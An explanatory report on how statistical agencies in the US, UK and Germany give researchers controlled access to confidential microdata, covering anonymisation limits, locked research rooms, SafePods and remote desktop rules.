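# Secure research environments at statistical agencies

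## What secure research environments are and why agencies built them

Statistical agencies collect microdata (records on individual people, households or firms) through censuses and business surveys, and publish totals and averages compiled from them. Many agencies also let outside researchers work on the microdata, as long as it stays under the agency's control. The researchers work in a secure research environment, which people in the UK call a trusted research environment. This is a place or computer system where they run their analysis and from which they take away only results that staff have checked. In the United States, the Census Bureau operates a network of Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service (SRS). Germany's Federal Employment Agency has a research data centre, the FDZ, at its Institute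 for Employment Research (IAB).

### What published tables leave out

Between 1997 and 2007, Chinese goods took a growing share of the US market, and American factories lost jobs. Some factories closed, some shrank, and others stopped making things but continued as warehouses or design offices. In a published table of jobs by county and industry, a factory that becomes a warehouse looks the same as a factory that closes while a warehouse opens in the same county, because manufacturing jobs fall and warehouse jobs rise in both cases.

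*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) found that plants that stayed open but switched their main activity, for example to wholesale or research, accounted for about 40% of the manufacturing jobs lost to Chinese competition. The death of whole firms, net of new ones, accounted for only a quarter. The study separated the two by using the Longitudinal Business Database in an FSRDC. This confidential file follows private US workplaces outside farming from year to year and links each one to the firm that owns it. The public alternative, a Census Bureau series called County Business Patterns, could not have shown this. For some combinations of place and industry, it gives only a range for the number of jobs, because an exact figure might expose a single employer.

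Bloom and colleagues also found that new service jobs on average made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, which earlier studies had not found. Better data did not settle this disagreement. Bloom and colleagues trace it to choices about how to measure a region's exposure to imports, and they say that none of the choices is necessarily right or wrong. The result on switching plants, however, did depend on better data, because researchers need records on individual plants to see a switch.

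### Why removing the names is not enough

The Census Bureau cannot legally post such a file online. Title 13, the US census law, forbids any publication from which a reader could identify a particular person's or establishment's data, and it lets only sworn staff examine individual reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025). A confidentiality rule in Title 26, the tax code, also covers records that come from tax returns.

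Deleting the names would not solve the problem. Here is an invented file covering everyone in a very small town:

| District | Born | Sex | Occupation | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1984 | F | Teacher | 41,000 |
| Harbour | 1984 | F | Teacher | 44,000 |
| Harbour | 1979 | M | Electrician | 39,000 |
| Harbour | 1979 | M | Electrician | 46,000 |
| Harbour | 1958 | F | Vet | 97,000 |
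| Hill | 1961 | F | Teacher | 52,000 |

A neighbour who knows that the vet in the Harbour district is a woman in her sixties can find her income, because only one row fits. The two younger teachers are somewhat safer because their rows match except for income, but anyone who knows one of them can still learn that she earns either 41,000 or 44,000.

To publish the file, the agency would have to make it less detailed. It could merge the districts, give birth years only as "before 1965" or "1965 and later", turn the occupations into "professional" and "skilled trade", and show every income above 50,000 as "over 50,000". The vet and the older teacher would then have identical rows, so the neighbour would learn very little, but researchers could no longer compare vets with teachers, compare the two districts, or see how high the top incomes go. Releasing a random sample of the rows would keep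 more of the detail, but it gives the least protection to the people who stand out most. If the vet's row is in the sample, it is still the only one that fits the vet.

Firms are even harder to hide. A county may have thirty cafés and one shipyard, and an agency can disguise the shipyard only by removing the size and industry that make it worth studying. Ritchie, writing from inside ONS in *Secure access to confidential microdata* (2008), said that anonymising business or health data tends to destroy everything of interest for research. The Census Bureau looked into public files of business records and concluded around 1990 that it could not yet make one that kept responses confidential, according to the history in its *2007 Research Report* (2008). Linking records from several sources makes the problem worse, because each source adds attributes that could identify someone. The FDZ has generally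 given up distributing anonymised copies of its linked data because they would lose too much information, according to Antoni and Schmucker in *The Research Data Centre of the German Federal Employment Agency*.

All of these judgements come from agencies that run secure environments, so the agencies have some interest in the conclusion. But ONS and the FDZ also release anonymised files when the data remain useful after anonymisation, as is the case with many of ONS's social surveys. They therefore don't seem to be using confidentiality as an excuse to restrict access to all their data.

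In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Census Bureau researchers tested a full-scale attack on their own agency's published tables. From 34 of the 180 sets of tables, they rebuilt individual records with five attributes: census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Within the blocks they rebuilt perfectly, they could infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group on their block.

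Critics dispute what such attacks prove. Responding to an earlier version of the bureau's claim, Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the same tables, and that each would assign different identities to the records. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) adds that the bureau had compiled the tables from records it had already altered for protection, so vulnerable people were still safe. This dispute is about tables, from which an attacker must first reconstruct the records. Someone who holds the microdata can skip that step, so the objection about multiple reconstructions gives an agency little reason to think a detailed file would be safe to publish.

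### Ways to give access

Between a public download and a locked room there are several compromises.

| Route | What the researcher gets | What it trades away |
|---|---|---|
| Public file | A heavily anonymised file, open to anyone | Most of the detail, and any control over later use |
| Licensed copy | A less anonymised file to keep at an approved institution under contract | Some detail; the agency has to rely on the institution to guard its copy |
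| Remote execution | Checked results from code that runs on the agency's computers | Any sight of the records |
| Remote desktop | A live view of the records on a screen elsewhere, while data and processing stay on the agency's servers | Some control over who else can see the screen, and the freedom to copy anything out |
| Enclave | The same kind of view, in a locked and monitored room | The researcher's time and travel |

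In *Data access*, a guide for German research data centres, Hoffstätter and Linne (2024) advise centres to choose the least restrictive route that the sensitivity of the data allows, partly because tighter routes often cost more to run. They count remote execution and the enclave as equally restrictive. Remote execution involves no travel, but writing code for records that one can't see is hard, because a strange value that would be obvious on the screen may show up only as a strange result. An agency can, however, use remote execution for data that it could not let an outsider look at.

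Most large providers offer more than one way to access their data. The IAB delivers anonymised files directly to research institutions and makes more sensitive products available only through remote processing or an on-site visit. A single survey can exist in several versions, from a coarse file for teaching to a nearly complete one for the enclave.

Agencies usually describe the controls on all these routes with a scheme called the Five Safes. Ritchie set out an early version for ONS's own laboratory. *Safe projects* have a valid research purpose. *Safe people* are researchers with the training and the incentive to follow the rules. *Safe settings* are the technical and physical barriers that stop anyone from carrying records out. *Safe data* in themselves reveal little about anyone, and *safe outputs* are results that identify nobody. An agency can relax one control if it tightens another,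 so a public file relies almost wholly on safe data, while an enclave relies on the other four. Ritchie wrote that ONS listed safe data "for completeness" and planned as if the data were always unsafe. ONS now defines safe data as data that it has de-identified before access. In practice it may replace a business's reference number with an ONS code that means nothing outside the SRS but still lets researchers match one table to another. The code hides the shipyard's name, but researchers can still see that there is only one shipyard.

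### How the services began

American economists asked for regional data centres thirty years before they got one. In 1964 a committee advising the Census Bureau discussed putting such centres in universities. The bureau was already studying the idea, but confidentiality and cost were obstacles. Meanwhile, only bureau staff could work with the records. In 1965 the Harvard economist Zvi Griliches began leading a project on industrial research and development under this arrangement. Bureau staff matched the files, ran the estimates and reviewed every result before it went to the outside researchers. The final draft reached a conference in 1975. The bureau's own history calls the process expensive and slow.

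In 1982 the Census Bureau opened its Center for Economic Studies to build files that follow businesses over time. Outside researchers could send in programs for the staff to run, or they could obtain Special Sworn Status, which binds them to confidentiality for life under the same penalties that bureau employees face. Sworn researchers still had to travel to headquarters near Washington, the only place the files were available, according to the grant summary in Penn State's *Expanding Access to Census Data*. That grant, which the National Science Foundation made in February 1994, set up a pilot centre in the bureau's Boston regional office, the first outside headquarters. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh opened the next one in 1997.

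In January 1998, the Census Bureau's *Establishing New Research Data Centers (RDCs)* (1998) invited universities and other nonprofit organisations to apply to host new centres. The bureau said it could support up to four more in the next two or three years. Applicants had to show that enough good researchers worked nearby and that they had a sound plan for long-term funding. At least one Census Bureau employee would work on site, partly to pass on the bureau's "culture of confidentiality". The law that allowed such partnerships also required them to benefit the bureau, for instance by improving its data.

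The National Center for Health Statistics, a separate federal agency, set up its own research data centre in the same year. The agency's public files leave out details that could identify someone, such as geography, genetic data and sometimes age or income. Its *Procedures and Costs for Use of the Research Data Center* (2010) explains that these omissions hindered one of its parent department's goals, producing more estimates for states and local areas. By 2010 researchers could work at the agency's own sites or at a Census Bureau centre, submit programs through an automated system, or e-mail them to staff.

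Academics in Britain began asking for ONS's business data in the late 1990s. The legal status of the data made access difficult, and nobody had organised the files for research. ONS drew up a strategy at the end of 2002 and in January 2004 opened a pilot, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, the forerunner of today's SRS. It used thin clients, terminals that only display work running on a central server, so researchers no longer had to be near the data. Ritchie writes that Denmark was then the only other European country with this technology. The laboratory started with ten academic researchers in four groups. Four years later it had 89 active projects and had trained about 400 people.

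In 1999 Germany's federal research ministry asked a commission how to open official records to researchers, and the commission recommended that public data producers set up research data centres. The Federal Statistical Office founded the first in 2001, according to the Leibniz Institute for Educational Trajectories (LIfBi), and the Federal Employment Agency followed with its own centre, the FDZ, in 2004. The timing suited the government, which had just required its labour market reforms of 2003 to 2005 to be evaluated. Antoni and Schmucker explain that the FDZ had to be part of the agency's research institute, the IAB, because no other part of the agency could legally store the administrative records permanently.

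### Their present size

The American network had 37 centres in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. The bureau and seven partner agencies supply data through it. A current count of projects is harder to find. A Census Bureau page last revised in April 2025 gives a total of more than 600 projects on the bureau's own data, but this includes both finished and running projects.

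ONS publishes quarterly figures for the SRS. In July 2026 it had 868 current projects and 149 datasets. In the previous twelve months, 254 projects had begun, including any that had since closed. ONS's undated notice *The future of the Secure Research Service* announced a planned move to a successor and put the number of accredited researchers (people approved under UK law to use de-identified government data) at around 6,000, with about 1,500 active at any one time.

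The FDZ had 1,433 users and 663 projects in the second half of 2025. The IAB's *Number of users and projects at the FDZ* shows that both numbers have barely changed since early 2023. They cover all users in all projects, so they probably include people who work with an anonymised copy at their own institution.

The German projects seem to turn over much faster. Umkehrer (2024), in *Meet-the-Data @ Amtliche Statistik*, reported more than 450 new FDZ projects a year against a stock of 670, which would mean a typical project lasts about a year and a half. The same rough calculation for the SRS gives nearly three and a half years. Some of that difference may come from inactive SRS projects still counted as open, since the ONS notice asked researchers to close projects they were no longer working on.

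## How a locked research room works

An FSRDC is a locked room inside a university, a Federal Reserve Bank or another host institution. It typically has about nine terminals and an office for a Census Bureau administrator. The records are on servers at the bureau's computer centre in Bowie, Maryland, and the terminals receive only an image of the server's screen.

### A day at an American centre

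The Census Bureau describes the routine in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026). At some centres a researcher has to reserve a terminal in advance, and she may need the university's card to enter the building. To enter the research room, she uses a Census Bureau badge and, at some centres, an alarm code. She has to use her badge even if a colleague is walking in just ahead of her. She must not let in a colleague who has forgotten his badge, or any cleaners, repair staff or security guards. The only exception is an emergency such as a fire.

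A researcher has to leave her laptop, tablet and memory sticks outside. She uses a thin client, which has no hard drive, to log in to a virtual desktop on the bureau's servers. Her user name for this is sometimes called the "James Bond ID". From there she logs in to the Integrated Research Environment, a Linux system with the data and the statistical software, and opens her project space. Each project has its own space, which its members share, and the only confidential data in it are those the bureau approved for that project.

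From then on, the work is much like ordinary data analysis, but without e-mail or a search engine. She can write a program in Stata or R, run it in Bowie and read the result on her screen. If a co-author is working at another centre, they can message each other inside the project space. Some centres also have a telephone for calls between research rooms, but callers may not discuss individual respondents or results that the bureau hasn't cleared.

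The researcher can also print, but every page has a watermark that forbids disclosure. If a page contains federal tax information, she must log it when she prints it and again when she shreds it.

Before leaving, the researcher locks her papers in a cabinet or shreds them, logs off and makes sure the door is secure. She takes home no files, printouts or notes. If she goes 24 days without logging in or changing her password, the bureau disables her account and she has to ask the administrator to restore it.

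### What each layer stops

The Census Bureau's *Guidelines for the Development and Operation of a Federal Statistical Research Data Center* (2017) sets out the building requirements for institutions that want to host a centre. The bureau's web page *Secure Research Facilities*, last revised in April 2025, lists much of the same equipment. The bureau doesn't always explain why equipment is required, but the purpose of most items is clear.

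| Layer | Leak it is there to stop |
|---|---|
| Walls that run from floor slab to floor slab | Someone climbing in through the space above a suspended ceiling |
| Solid-core doors, window locks, bars or frosted film, mesh over large air ducts | A break-in, or someone reading a screen from outside |
| Badge reader | Entry by people whom the bureau hasn't approved |
| Motion sensors and alarm | Entry while the room should be empty |
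| Security cameras | Misconduct by people who have a right to be inside |
| Thin client | Copying records to a disk or memory stick |
| Encrypted line to Bowie | Interception between the room and the servers |
| No internet | Sending records out by e-mail or upload |
| Logged activity | Misuse that staff would otherwise never notice, such as browsing records out of curiosity |

Although the room holds no data files and its terminals can't store anything, confidential records are on the screen while a researcher is logged in, and printouts may be in the cabinets overnight. The walls limit who can see either of them. There is also a legal reason for the walls, because some projects use federal tax information and every centre therefore has to meet the Internal Revenue Service's security standard for agencies that handle it. The Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, inspects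 each room before it opens and periodically afterwards.

Several organisations share control of the room. The host institution builds it and installs the motion sensors and alarm. The Commerce Department's Office of Security runs the badge readers and the cameras, and its staff can view the video at Census Bureau headquarters. The bureau supplies the terminals, and its computer staff monitor what people do on the servers. The bureau also issues the badge for the main door, so a university can't simply let in one of its own professors.

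The thin client probably protects against large-scale theft better than any other layer. On an ordinary computer, a researcher could copy millions of records to a memory stick in minutes. A thin client accepts only keystrokes and mouse movements, so she would have to copy the records by hand or photograph them one screenful at a time. Logs and cameras help staff find out afterwards what happened, and may deter people who know this, but they don't block anything.

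### What only rules can stop

A researcher has to see the records to work with them, and she can remember, write down or photograph anything she sees.

The bureau reduces the risk from what researchers remember by removing names, addresses and Social Security numbers from its files on people. Where researchers need to link records, it supplies a code instead, much as ONS does for businesses. The vet in the invented town would still stand out. In its guidelines, the bureau promises to remove these identifiers only from files on people. In its handbook, it tells researchers to keep employers' tax identification numbers out of any programs they save for later projects, which suggests that at least some business files contain those numbers.

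The remaining protections depend on the researcher's conduct. She may take notes by hand but must leave them in the room. To keep a copy, she has to type them up and submit them for review. She may not put an unreviewed result into an e-mail from memory, even to a bureau employee. Outside the room, she may not discuss it even with a co-author who has taken the same oath and may have seen the same table. These rules also cover whether an effect is positive or negative. She also may not reveal that a particular company is in the data.

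Phones are a security risk, and the bureau's publications differ on how researchers may use them. *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, a web page last revised in September 2025, lets researchers bring a phone but use it only for emergencies. The handbook, dated February 2026, is more relaxed and lets them listen to music already downloaded to the phone, even through Bluetooth headphones. They may not call, text, browse or stream in the room, and they have to step outside to answer a call.

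Both versions allow a camera in the room. Someone who photographed the screen could be seen by the security cameras, or by the administrator if one were there, and could face penalties ranging from suspension to prosecution, but no technical barrier would stop them. Some other centres are stricter. DeZIM.fdz, the research data centre of a German institute for migration research, allows phones and cameras at the workstation only with its own security seal on them. Visitors who need to look something up online can use their laptops at a table near the entrance.

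Researchers in a shared room may also glimpse one another's screens, so the bureau has everyone at a centre take an annual course on protecting federal tax information, including people whose projects don't use any.

### Administrators and branch rooms

The Census Bureau requires each centre's administrator to be on site for at least 20 hours a week. A senior administrator helps researchers develop proposals and promotes the centre. Up to half of the centres may instead have a junior administrator, who mainly handles access and security, and some hire a student intern for this job. Most researchers can enter outside business hours, including on holidays, so someone could spend whole days at a terminal with no bureau employee present. During those hours the bureau relies on cameras, logs and the researcher's honesty.

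An existing centre can also open a branch, which needs the same walls, alarms and terminals as a full centre but operates under the main centre's legal agreement. If the branch is within 50 miles of the main centre, one administrator may cover both rooms, though this would presumably take a full working week because the 20-hour minimum applies to branches too. A branch between 50 and 250 miles away must have its own part-time administrator. Beyond 250 miles, the bureau does not accept a branch, and the institution has to open a full centre with its own agreement.

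Branches save on paperwork and perhaps on staff, but each needs a purpose-built room. According to the Census Bureau, researchers need prior approval to use another centre, even for two weeks during a research trip. To add a second centre permanently, a project must show that at least one member will work there for a significant time. The second centre's director must also agree and may charge a separate fee.

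### Guest workplaces for German data

The FDZ brought its data closer to researchers by using rooms that other institutions had already secured. Researchers previously had to travel to Nuremberg to work with its microdata on site. Since October 2011 they have also been able to connect from other sites. The first of these sites were four research data centres of Germany's regional statistical offices, the Federal Employment Agency's own university in Mannheim, and the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

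The FDZ had to control terminals in buildings run by other people, and *Technical and organisational measures for remote access to the micro data* (Heining and Bender, 2012) describes how it did so. The FDZ regularly sent each German site a list of people with valid contracts. When a visitor arrived for an appointment, local staff checked her passport or identity card against the list and unlocked the room. The thin client inside had no ports for memory sticks or printers, and she could use only a web browser locked to one preset page.

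On that page she entered her own user name and password. The connection to Nuremberg also required a second password, which only the local supervisor knew. The supervisor did not know the visitor's password and had no access to the records. If the terminal stood idle, the connection broke and the supervisor had to enter the second password again. A thief with the visitor's login would therefore still have needed a terminal at an approved site and the supervisor's help.

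Heining and Bender also describe much closer supervision at FDZ sites than the American centres require. Visitors could use the terminal only while the supervisor was on site. They were not allowed to use phones or cameras, communicate with anyone outside the room or copy anything from the screen by hand, and the supervisor had to enforce these rules. The American centres allow researchers to take handwritten notes as long as the notes stay in the room.

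If a project used several data products, the FDZ put each in its own directory on the server and prevented the user from moving records between them, because linking the products could make people easier to identify.

The FDZ now has 23 sites, according to its list *Contact details for FDZ locations*. Seven are in Germany, seven elsewhere in the European Union, and nine in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Constant supervision limits when people can work there. Nuremberg is open 38 hours a week and Berlin 24. Dresden has regular hours only on Mondays and Wednesdays, though visitors can arrange other times. Space may also be limited. The Luxembourg site has one desk for FDZ data, according to LISER's *Safe room appointment*. Only the staff in Nuremberg give advice on the data.

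In *On-site Use and Remote Data Access*, the FDZ also asks researchers to book a visit at least two weeks ahead. According to its manual chapter *On-site visits*, new users receive half of their first password by e-mail and half by post, so a stolen letter or a hacked inbox isn't enough to log in. Researchers must upload any programs they wrote at home at least three business days before the visit so that staff can review them. Visitors can't take home what they produce at the terminal, so they submit their programs to the FDZ's remote execution system to obtain results.

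Despite the effort, the FDZ recommends that every project visit at least once before first using remote execution or a remote desktop, especially if its data are complex. It says researchers get to know the data faster and more conveniently on site and can complete the time-consuming preparation there.

Some partner institutions have rooms that give access to several countries' data. GESIS, a German social science institute, has safe rooms in Cologne and Mannheim. According to GESIS's *Secure Data Center*, both give access to records from the FDZ, the UK Data Service and the French secure access centre (CASD), and Mannheim also offers data from the Netherlands. A researcher can use German, British and French records in Cologne, but she has to apply to each provider separately.

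### The same room, but different data abroad

Outside the European Union, setting up the same room has not been enough to get the same data. The FDZ at first had one of its own employees on site in Ann Arbor, but it planned to rely on local staff at its next American sites, Berkeley and Cornell. Heining and Bender write that these staff would swear to follow German data protection law, and that the FDZ would train them and visit regularly to check on them. The equipment would be the same as in Germany.

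The FDZ anonymises its data further before anyone can use them at a site in the United States, Canada or the UK, citing data protection regulations. The extra work is too much for a short stay, so researchers staying less than nine months in one of these countries can't use the sites there. A project that has received the more anonymised version can't switch back to the original. A researcher at Princeton has an FDZ terminal on campus, but for the full detail she must travel to a site in the EU or submit programs for remote execution.

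This arrangement gives American researchers a terminal closer to home but lets them see less data. The FDZ treats data accessed in California differently from data accessed in Nuremberg, even though the rooms may be equally secure. This suggests that its safeguards depend on the law where the room is located as well as on the room itself.

### Britain's prefabricated booths

The UK has a standard design for the room, called a SafePod. *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK*, published by ADR UK, the programme that funds the network, describes it as a small prefabricated room that typically stands in a university library. According to the SafePod Network's *About A Safepod*, it measures 2.66 by 3.33 metres and is 2.35 metres high. One person can work inside, or two if they belong to the same project. The room has door controls, a camera, an emergency alarm and automatic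 protection for the screen. The computer equipment is in a separate locked compartment that only a local coordinator may open.

All SafePods have the same design and procedures, so a data supplier only has to accredit one. The American approach takes more work because the Commerce Department has to inspect each centre individually. But a weakness in the standard design would presumably affect every SafePod.

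To provide access through a SafePod, a data provider can use the network's own thin client and secure connection, supply a thin client that links directly to its servers, or send an encrypted computer or hard drive that stays in the pod. Cambridge University Library says that in most cases there are no data inside the pod. If a provider does send a drive, the pod has to protect the records on it as well as the screen.

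The researcher books a SafePod online, and the data provider must approve the booking. The coordinator checks her identity and starts the session, then returns to close it. The network's procedures do not require the coordinator to stay, so a SafePod has less in-person supervision than the German sites had in 2012. The SafePod Network's *Secure data access Services* lists a review of camera footage among its safeguards. The network also has a page called *Behaviour recognition software* for listing booths with software that looks for signs of rule-breaking, but so far none has it.

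In *Using SafePods for accessing data*, Ali describes using ONS records to study people who had left the armed forces. By May 2025 he had made six visits to the SafePod, a booth behind glass walls in Glasgow Caledonian University's main library. He had to leave his belongings in a locker and could not take in a notebook or even a loose sheet of paper. He could take his phone only because he needed it for two-factor authentication when logging in to the SRS. This means the British booth allows a camera inside, as the American room does, but bans the paper that American researchers may use.

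Ali enjoyed the lack of distraction and thought the restrictions were minor and worth accepting, but he complained about the distance. He was working with colleagues in Edinburgh, which had no SafePod, and the drive to Glasgow could take an hour or more. He could reserve the booth for at most six hours a day, and when it was full, the next nearest was even farther away, in St Andrews. The Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research, which also administers the SafePod Network, published his account on its website, so his complaints may be better evidence than his praise.

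Lancaster University's *SafePod* describes a planned network of 25 booths across the UK that would remove the need for long journeys to a data provider's own room. When only four were open for booking, the network's director, Chris Dibben, said that important research had probably not happened because many researchers lacked secure and easy access. With the new booths, he said in the University of Nottingham's *safepod now available for bookings*, no researcher should be far from an access point. ADR UK now says only that many researchers can reach one within an hour. Even an hour each way took up a good part of Ali's day.

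In March 2025 the SafePod Network launched the SafePoint, a custom-built desk that an organisation installs in an approved room of its own. ADR UK describes it in *Secure data access opportunity from the SafePod Network* (2025) as a low-cost option with security similar to a SafePod's. One model has two desks with an electronic partition between them, so people on separate projects can work side by side. The London School of Economics opened the first group of SafePoints in January 2026, according to ADR UK (2026).

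The SafePod Network has also developed a prototype called the SafePack, which it expected to launch in 2026. The SafePack is a portable case with the network's computer equipment, a camera, screen protection and location tracking. The researcher plugs in a monitor, keyboard, mouse and network cable, and can then work from an office or at home.

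## How remote desktops replace the room

A researcher in an FSRDC already works through a remote desktop, since her thin client only shows a picture of records held in Maryland. According to the Census Bureau, if she has permission to work from home, she logs in to the same virtual desktop, and the records stay in Maryland. But at home she uses her own computer, and the bureau can't see who else is looking at the screen.

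### What crosses the network

Suppose she wants the average income of the teachers in the invented town.

1. She types a command. Her computer encrypts the keystrokes and sends them to the agency.
2. The virtual desktop receives them as if she had typed on a keyboard plugged into the server. The FSRDC version runs on Citrix software, according to Transparency Certified, a research transparency project.
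3. The statistical program reads the file and works out the average in the server's memory.
4. The virtual desktop displays the number in a window, and the server sends back an encrypted image of the part of the screen that has changed.
5. Her computer decrypts the image and shows it to her.

The file never leaves the server, but images of its contents can. If a researcher opens the file to find out why one income looks wrong, the rows she sees have crossed the network as an encrypted image, and her computer has had to decrypt it.

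A remote desktop makes copying the data slow but not impossible. If a screen holds 50 records, a file of a million records fills 20,000 screens, and a researcher who photographed one every five seconds would need about 28 hours. In an FSRDC, she would have to do this in front of a security camera. At home, she could leave a program to scroll through the file and take screenshots overnight. If the remote desktop software blocked screenshots, she could point a camera at the screen instead. The bureau logs what people do on its servers wherever they connect from, so its staff might notice 28 hours of scrolling.

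The researcher's computer is also a weak point, even if she is honest. A criminal who infected it could see whatever she viewed and might be able to type commands in her name. A thin client is a much harder target because she can't install anything on it.

### What the room provided

A home has no badge reader on the door, so a spouse or guest can walk in at any time. To reach the data, a thief may need only the login and a computer that can connect.

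The cameras are a bigger loss, because they make it risky to photograph a screen. Losing the administrator probably matters less for security, since most researchers can already work in the room when she is away. But she gets to know the researchers and can correct someone who has misunderstood a rule.

### Working from home in the United States

The U.S. Census Bureau gives home access only to researchers who have already worked in one of its secure rooms, called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). According to *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, new researchers must start their first project in an FSRDC, where they get a badge and orientation. They then take a course on remote access with their administrator, who checks that they understand the rules.

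The researcher has to choose a single place to work in her own home. Her university office doesn't qualify, perhaps because the bureau considers a spare room easier to control than an office that colleagues and cleaners can enter. She signs a Remote Access Agreement confirming that the place meets the bureau's requirements and accepting the penalties for breaking the rules. Her administrator inspects the place by video at least once a year. If she moves house, the bureau suspends her access until it has approved the new place.

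The Census Bureau bans phones, tablets and all other devices from the home office except the computer a researcher uses to connect, and she may not use the internet for anything else while she is logged in. The rule on phones is stricter than the one in the FSRDCs, which makes sense because a phone is more dangerous in a room without security cameras. But the bureau has little chance of catching someone who ignores the ban. A video inspection can show whether the room has a door and whether the screen faces a window, but not who or what is in the room at other times.

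The U.S. Census Bureau forbids any work from abroad, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026. A researcher approved to work from only one place can't work from her parents' house in the next state either.

Foreign nationals also can't get remote access, even if they are permanent residents, according to *Available Data*, an undated page from the Northwest FSRDC in Seattle. The bureau's own list of conditions for remote access includes no citizenship requirement. If the page is right, a foreign economist can pass the bureau's background check and work in the room for years without qualifying to work from home.

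Home access is available around the clock except during a government shutdown that affects the Census Bureau, according to NWFSRDC's *Research Facility and User Guildelines*. The room also closes during such a shutdown.

### Which projects qualify

The bureau decides on home access project by project. Every dataset in a project has to be eligible, so a researcher who adds one ineligible file to four eligible ones has to do all the work in the room. Even when a project is eligible, the bureau may approve only some of its members.

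Each agency that supplies data through the FSRDCs decides whether to allow home access. The U.S. Census Bureau lists six that don't:

- the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality
- the Bureau of Labor Statistics
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission
- the National Center for Health Statistics
- the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration
- the Federal Reserve Board's Microeconomic Surveys Unit

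The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics allow remote access, as does the Census Bureau for most of its own data. The Seattle centre lists only the three health agencies as refusing it. The Census Bureau's list is probably the safer guide, since it has a date and covers each partner agency separately.

An agency that refuses remote access through one system may still allow it through another. The National Center for Health Statistics doesn't accept remote work through the Census Bureau's arrangements, but it evidently does through its own Virtual Data Enclave, a separate service for some of its restricted data. Researchers who use the enclave must sign an additional data use agreement, according to PolicyRisk's *CDC Wants Your Take on Protecting Secret Research Data Forms* (2026), a summary of a government notice.

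### Whether tax records are eligible

Most of the U.S. Census Bureau's business data contain federal tax information, according to its *Apply for Access to Restricted-Use Census Bureau Microdata*. If the bureau excluded all such data from remote access, few economists who study firms could work at home. Its website gives two contradictory rules on remote access to them.

According to its remote access page of April 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau makes most of its data eligible for remote access, including data that combine census records with tax information, and lists the exceptions in a spreadsheet. According to its application page of June 22, 2026, however, the bureau allows home access only for projects that use Title 13 data alone, with no tax information.

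The June passage uses the same words that the Census Bureau had on its application page in May 2024, so the order of the dates doesn't show that the bureau opened home access to tax records and then closed it. The restriction goes back at least to March 2022, when Bondurant (2022) told prospective users in *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDC)*, a presentation from the Dallas-Fort Worth centre, that virtual access was for Title 13 data without tax information.

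The real change was therefore probably the decision to allow tax records, which came between March 2022 and April 2025. The page's wording in May 2024 suggests that it came in the last year of that period, but the page may already have been out of date.

The June page contains the address of a new application portal, so the bureau may have revised the page only to add it, which would explain the new date on the old rule. Federal agencies moved applications to the portal on June 15, 2026, as Washburn (2026) reported for the University of Nebraska-Lincoln in *Federal portal simplifies access to restricted data*. The bureau left other old material on the page. It still bans phones in the FSRDCs, although the bureau's February 2026 handbook allows them, and it says all project work must be done inside an FSRDC shortly before explaining who can work at home.

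The Census Bureau's other pages don't suggest a new ban either. In its February handbook, the bureau refers readers to the remote access page for details of the programme. In July 2026, after the supposed ban, it was still sending readers of its secure facilities page to the remote access page to check their eligibility.

Most projects with tax information are therefore probably still eligible, though the bureau could have changed its policy in June without updating the remote access page. Anyone who needs to work at home should ask an administrator before applying.

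The rules may change again. The bureau asked for public comments on its data security requirements by September 8, 2026, according to The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026).

### Approved organisations in Britain

The SRS approves both the organisation and the location from which a researcher connects. In 2019 it had access points inside government organisations and in ONS's own secure rooms, and ONS planned to offer more remote access (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019, *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*). SafePods have since added locations at universities.

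Unlike a private household, an organisation has staff who look after its computers, controls who enters the building, and can discipline an employee who breaks the rules. It also has a reason to do so if ONS could withdraw access from all its researchers over one person's misconduct. But more people walk past the screen in an office than in most homes.

Britain also has a long-running remote service outside ONS, the UK Data Service's Secure Lab. Arenas and colleagues describe it as a Citrix system that people can use on site or remotely, but only from the UK, and say it does not let them download data. In Scotland, the health service's secure environments give trusted researchers remote access through an encrypted connection.

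Bishop, Broeder and colleagues (2022), in *Remote Access to Sensitive Data in the Social Sciences and Humanities*, a European review, found that remote desktops had worked for years but that most still restricted which data they offered or where users could be. Some provided only official statistics, and some served researchers in only one country. Remote desktops can technically work across borders. Bishop and colleagues attribute these restrictions to limited money and differences in how countries apply European data protection law, among other things.

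Remote access to official records is more than twenty years old. Denmark was already using it when ONS opened its first laboratory in 2004. The pandemic made it much more widely expected. Bishop and colleagues write that researchers now assume they can reach data from more places, and that services which began with only on-site access have started to add remote desktops.

### Altered records in Germany

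The FDZ lets researchers use a remote desktop from their offices, but it alters some of the records first.

The remote desktop is a recent addition to on-site visits and remote execution. On-site visits require travel, and remote execution makes researchers work with data they cannot see. *Access to confidential data* (Dummert 2026) also lists waiting times for researchers and, for the research data centre (FDZ), the work of providing equipment and running the access points. A remote desktop in the researcher's own institution avoids much of this.

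The FDZ partly replaces the room with rules. The IAB's *Remote data access via remote desktop*, a chapter of the FDZ's manual, forbids users to photograph, print or otherwise copy what they see, or to give access to anyone not named in the project's contract. The FDZ would have trouble detecting a breach of either rule in someone else's office.

The FDZ therefore also changes the data for the remote desktop. It keeps two sets of folders for each project. One contains the project's usual data and is used for on-site visits and remote execution. In the other, which is for the remote desktop, the FDZ has anonymised sensitive variables further, but only at their most detailed level. For example, it alters the district where a person lives but not the federal state.

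A researcher who uses the remote desktop to compare the wages of people in two neighbouring Bavarian districts may find a gap that is too large or too small, because the FDZ has altered the district variable. The alteration doesn't affect a comparison between Bavaria and Saxony, because it keeps everyone in the right state.

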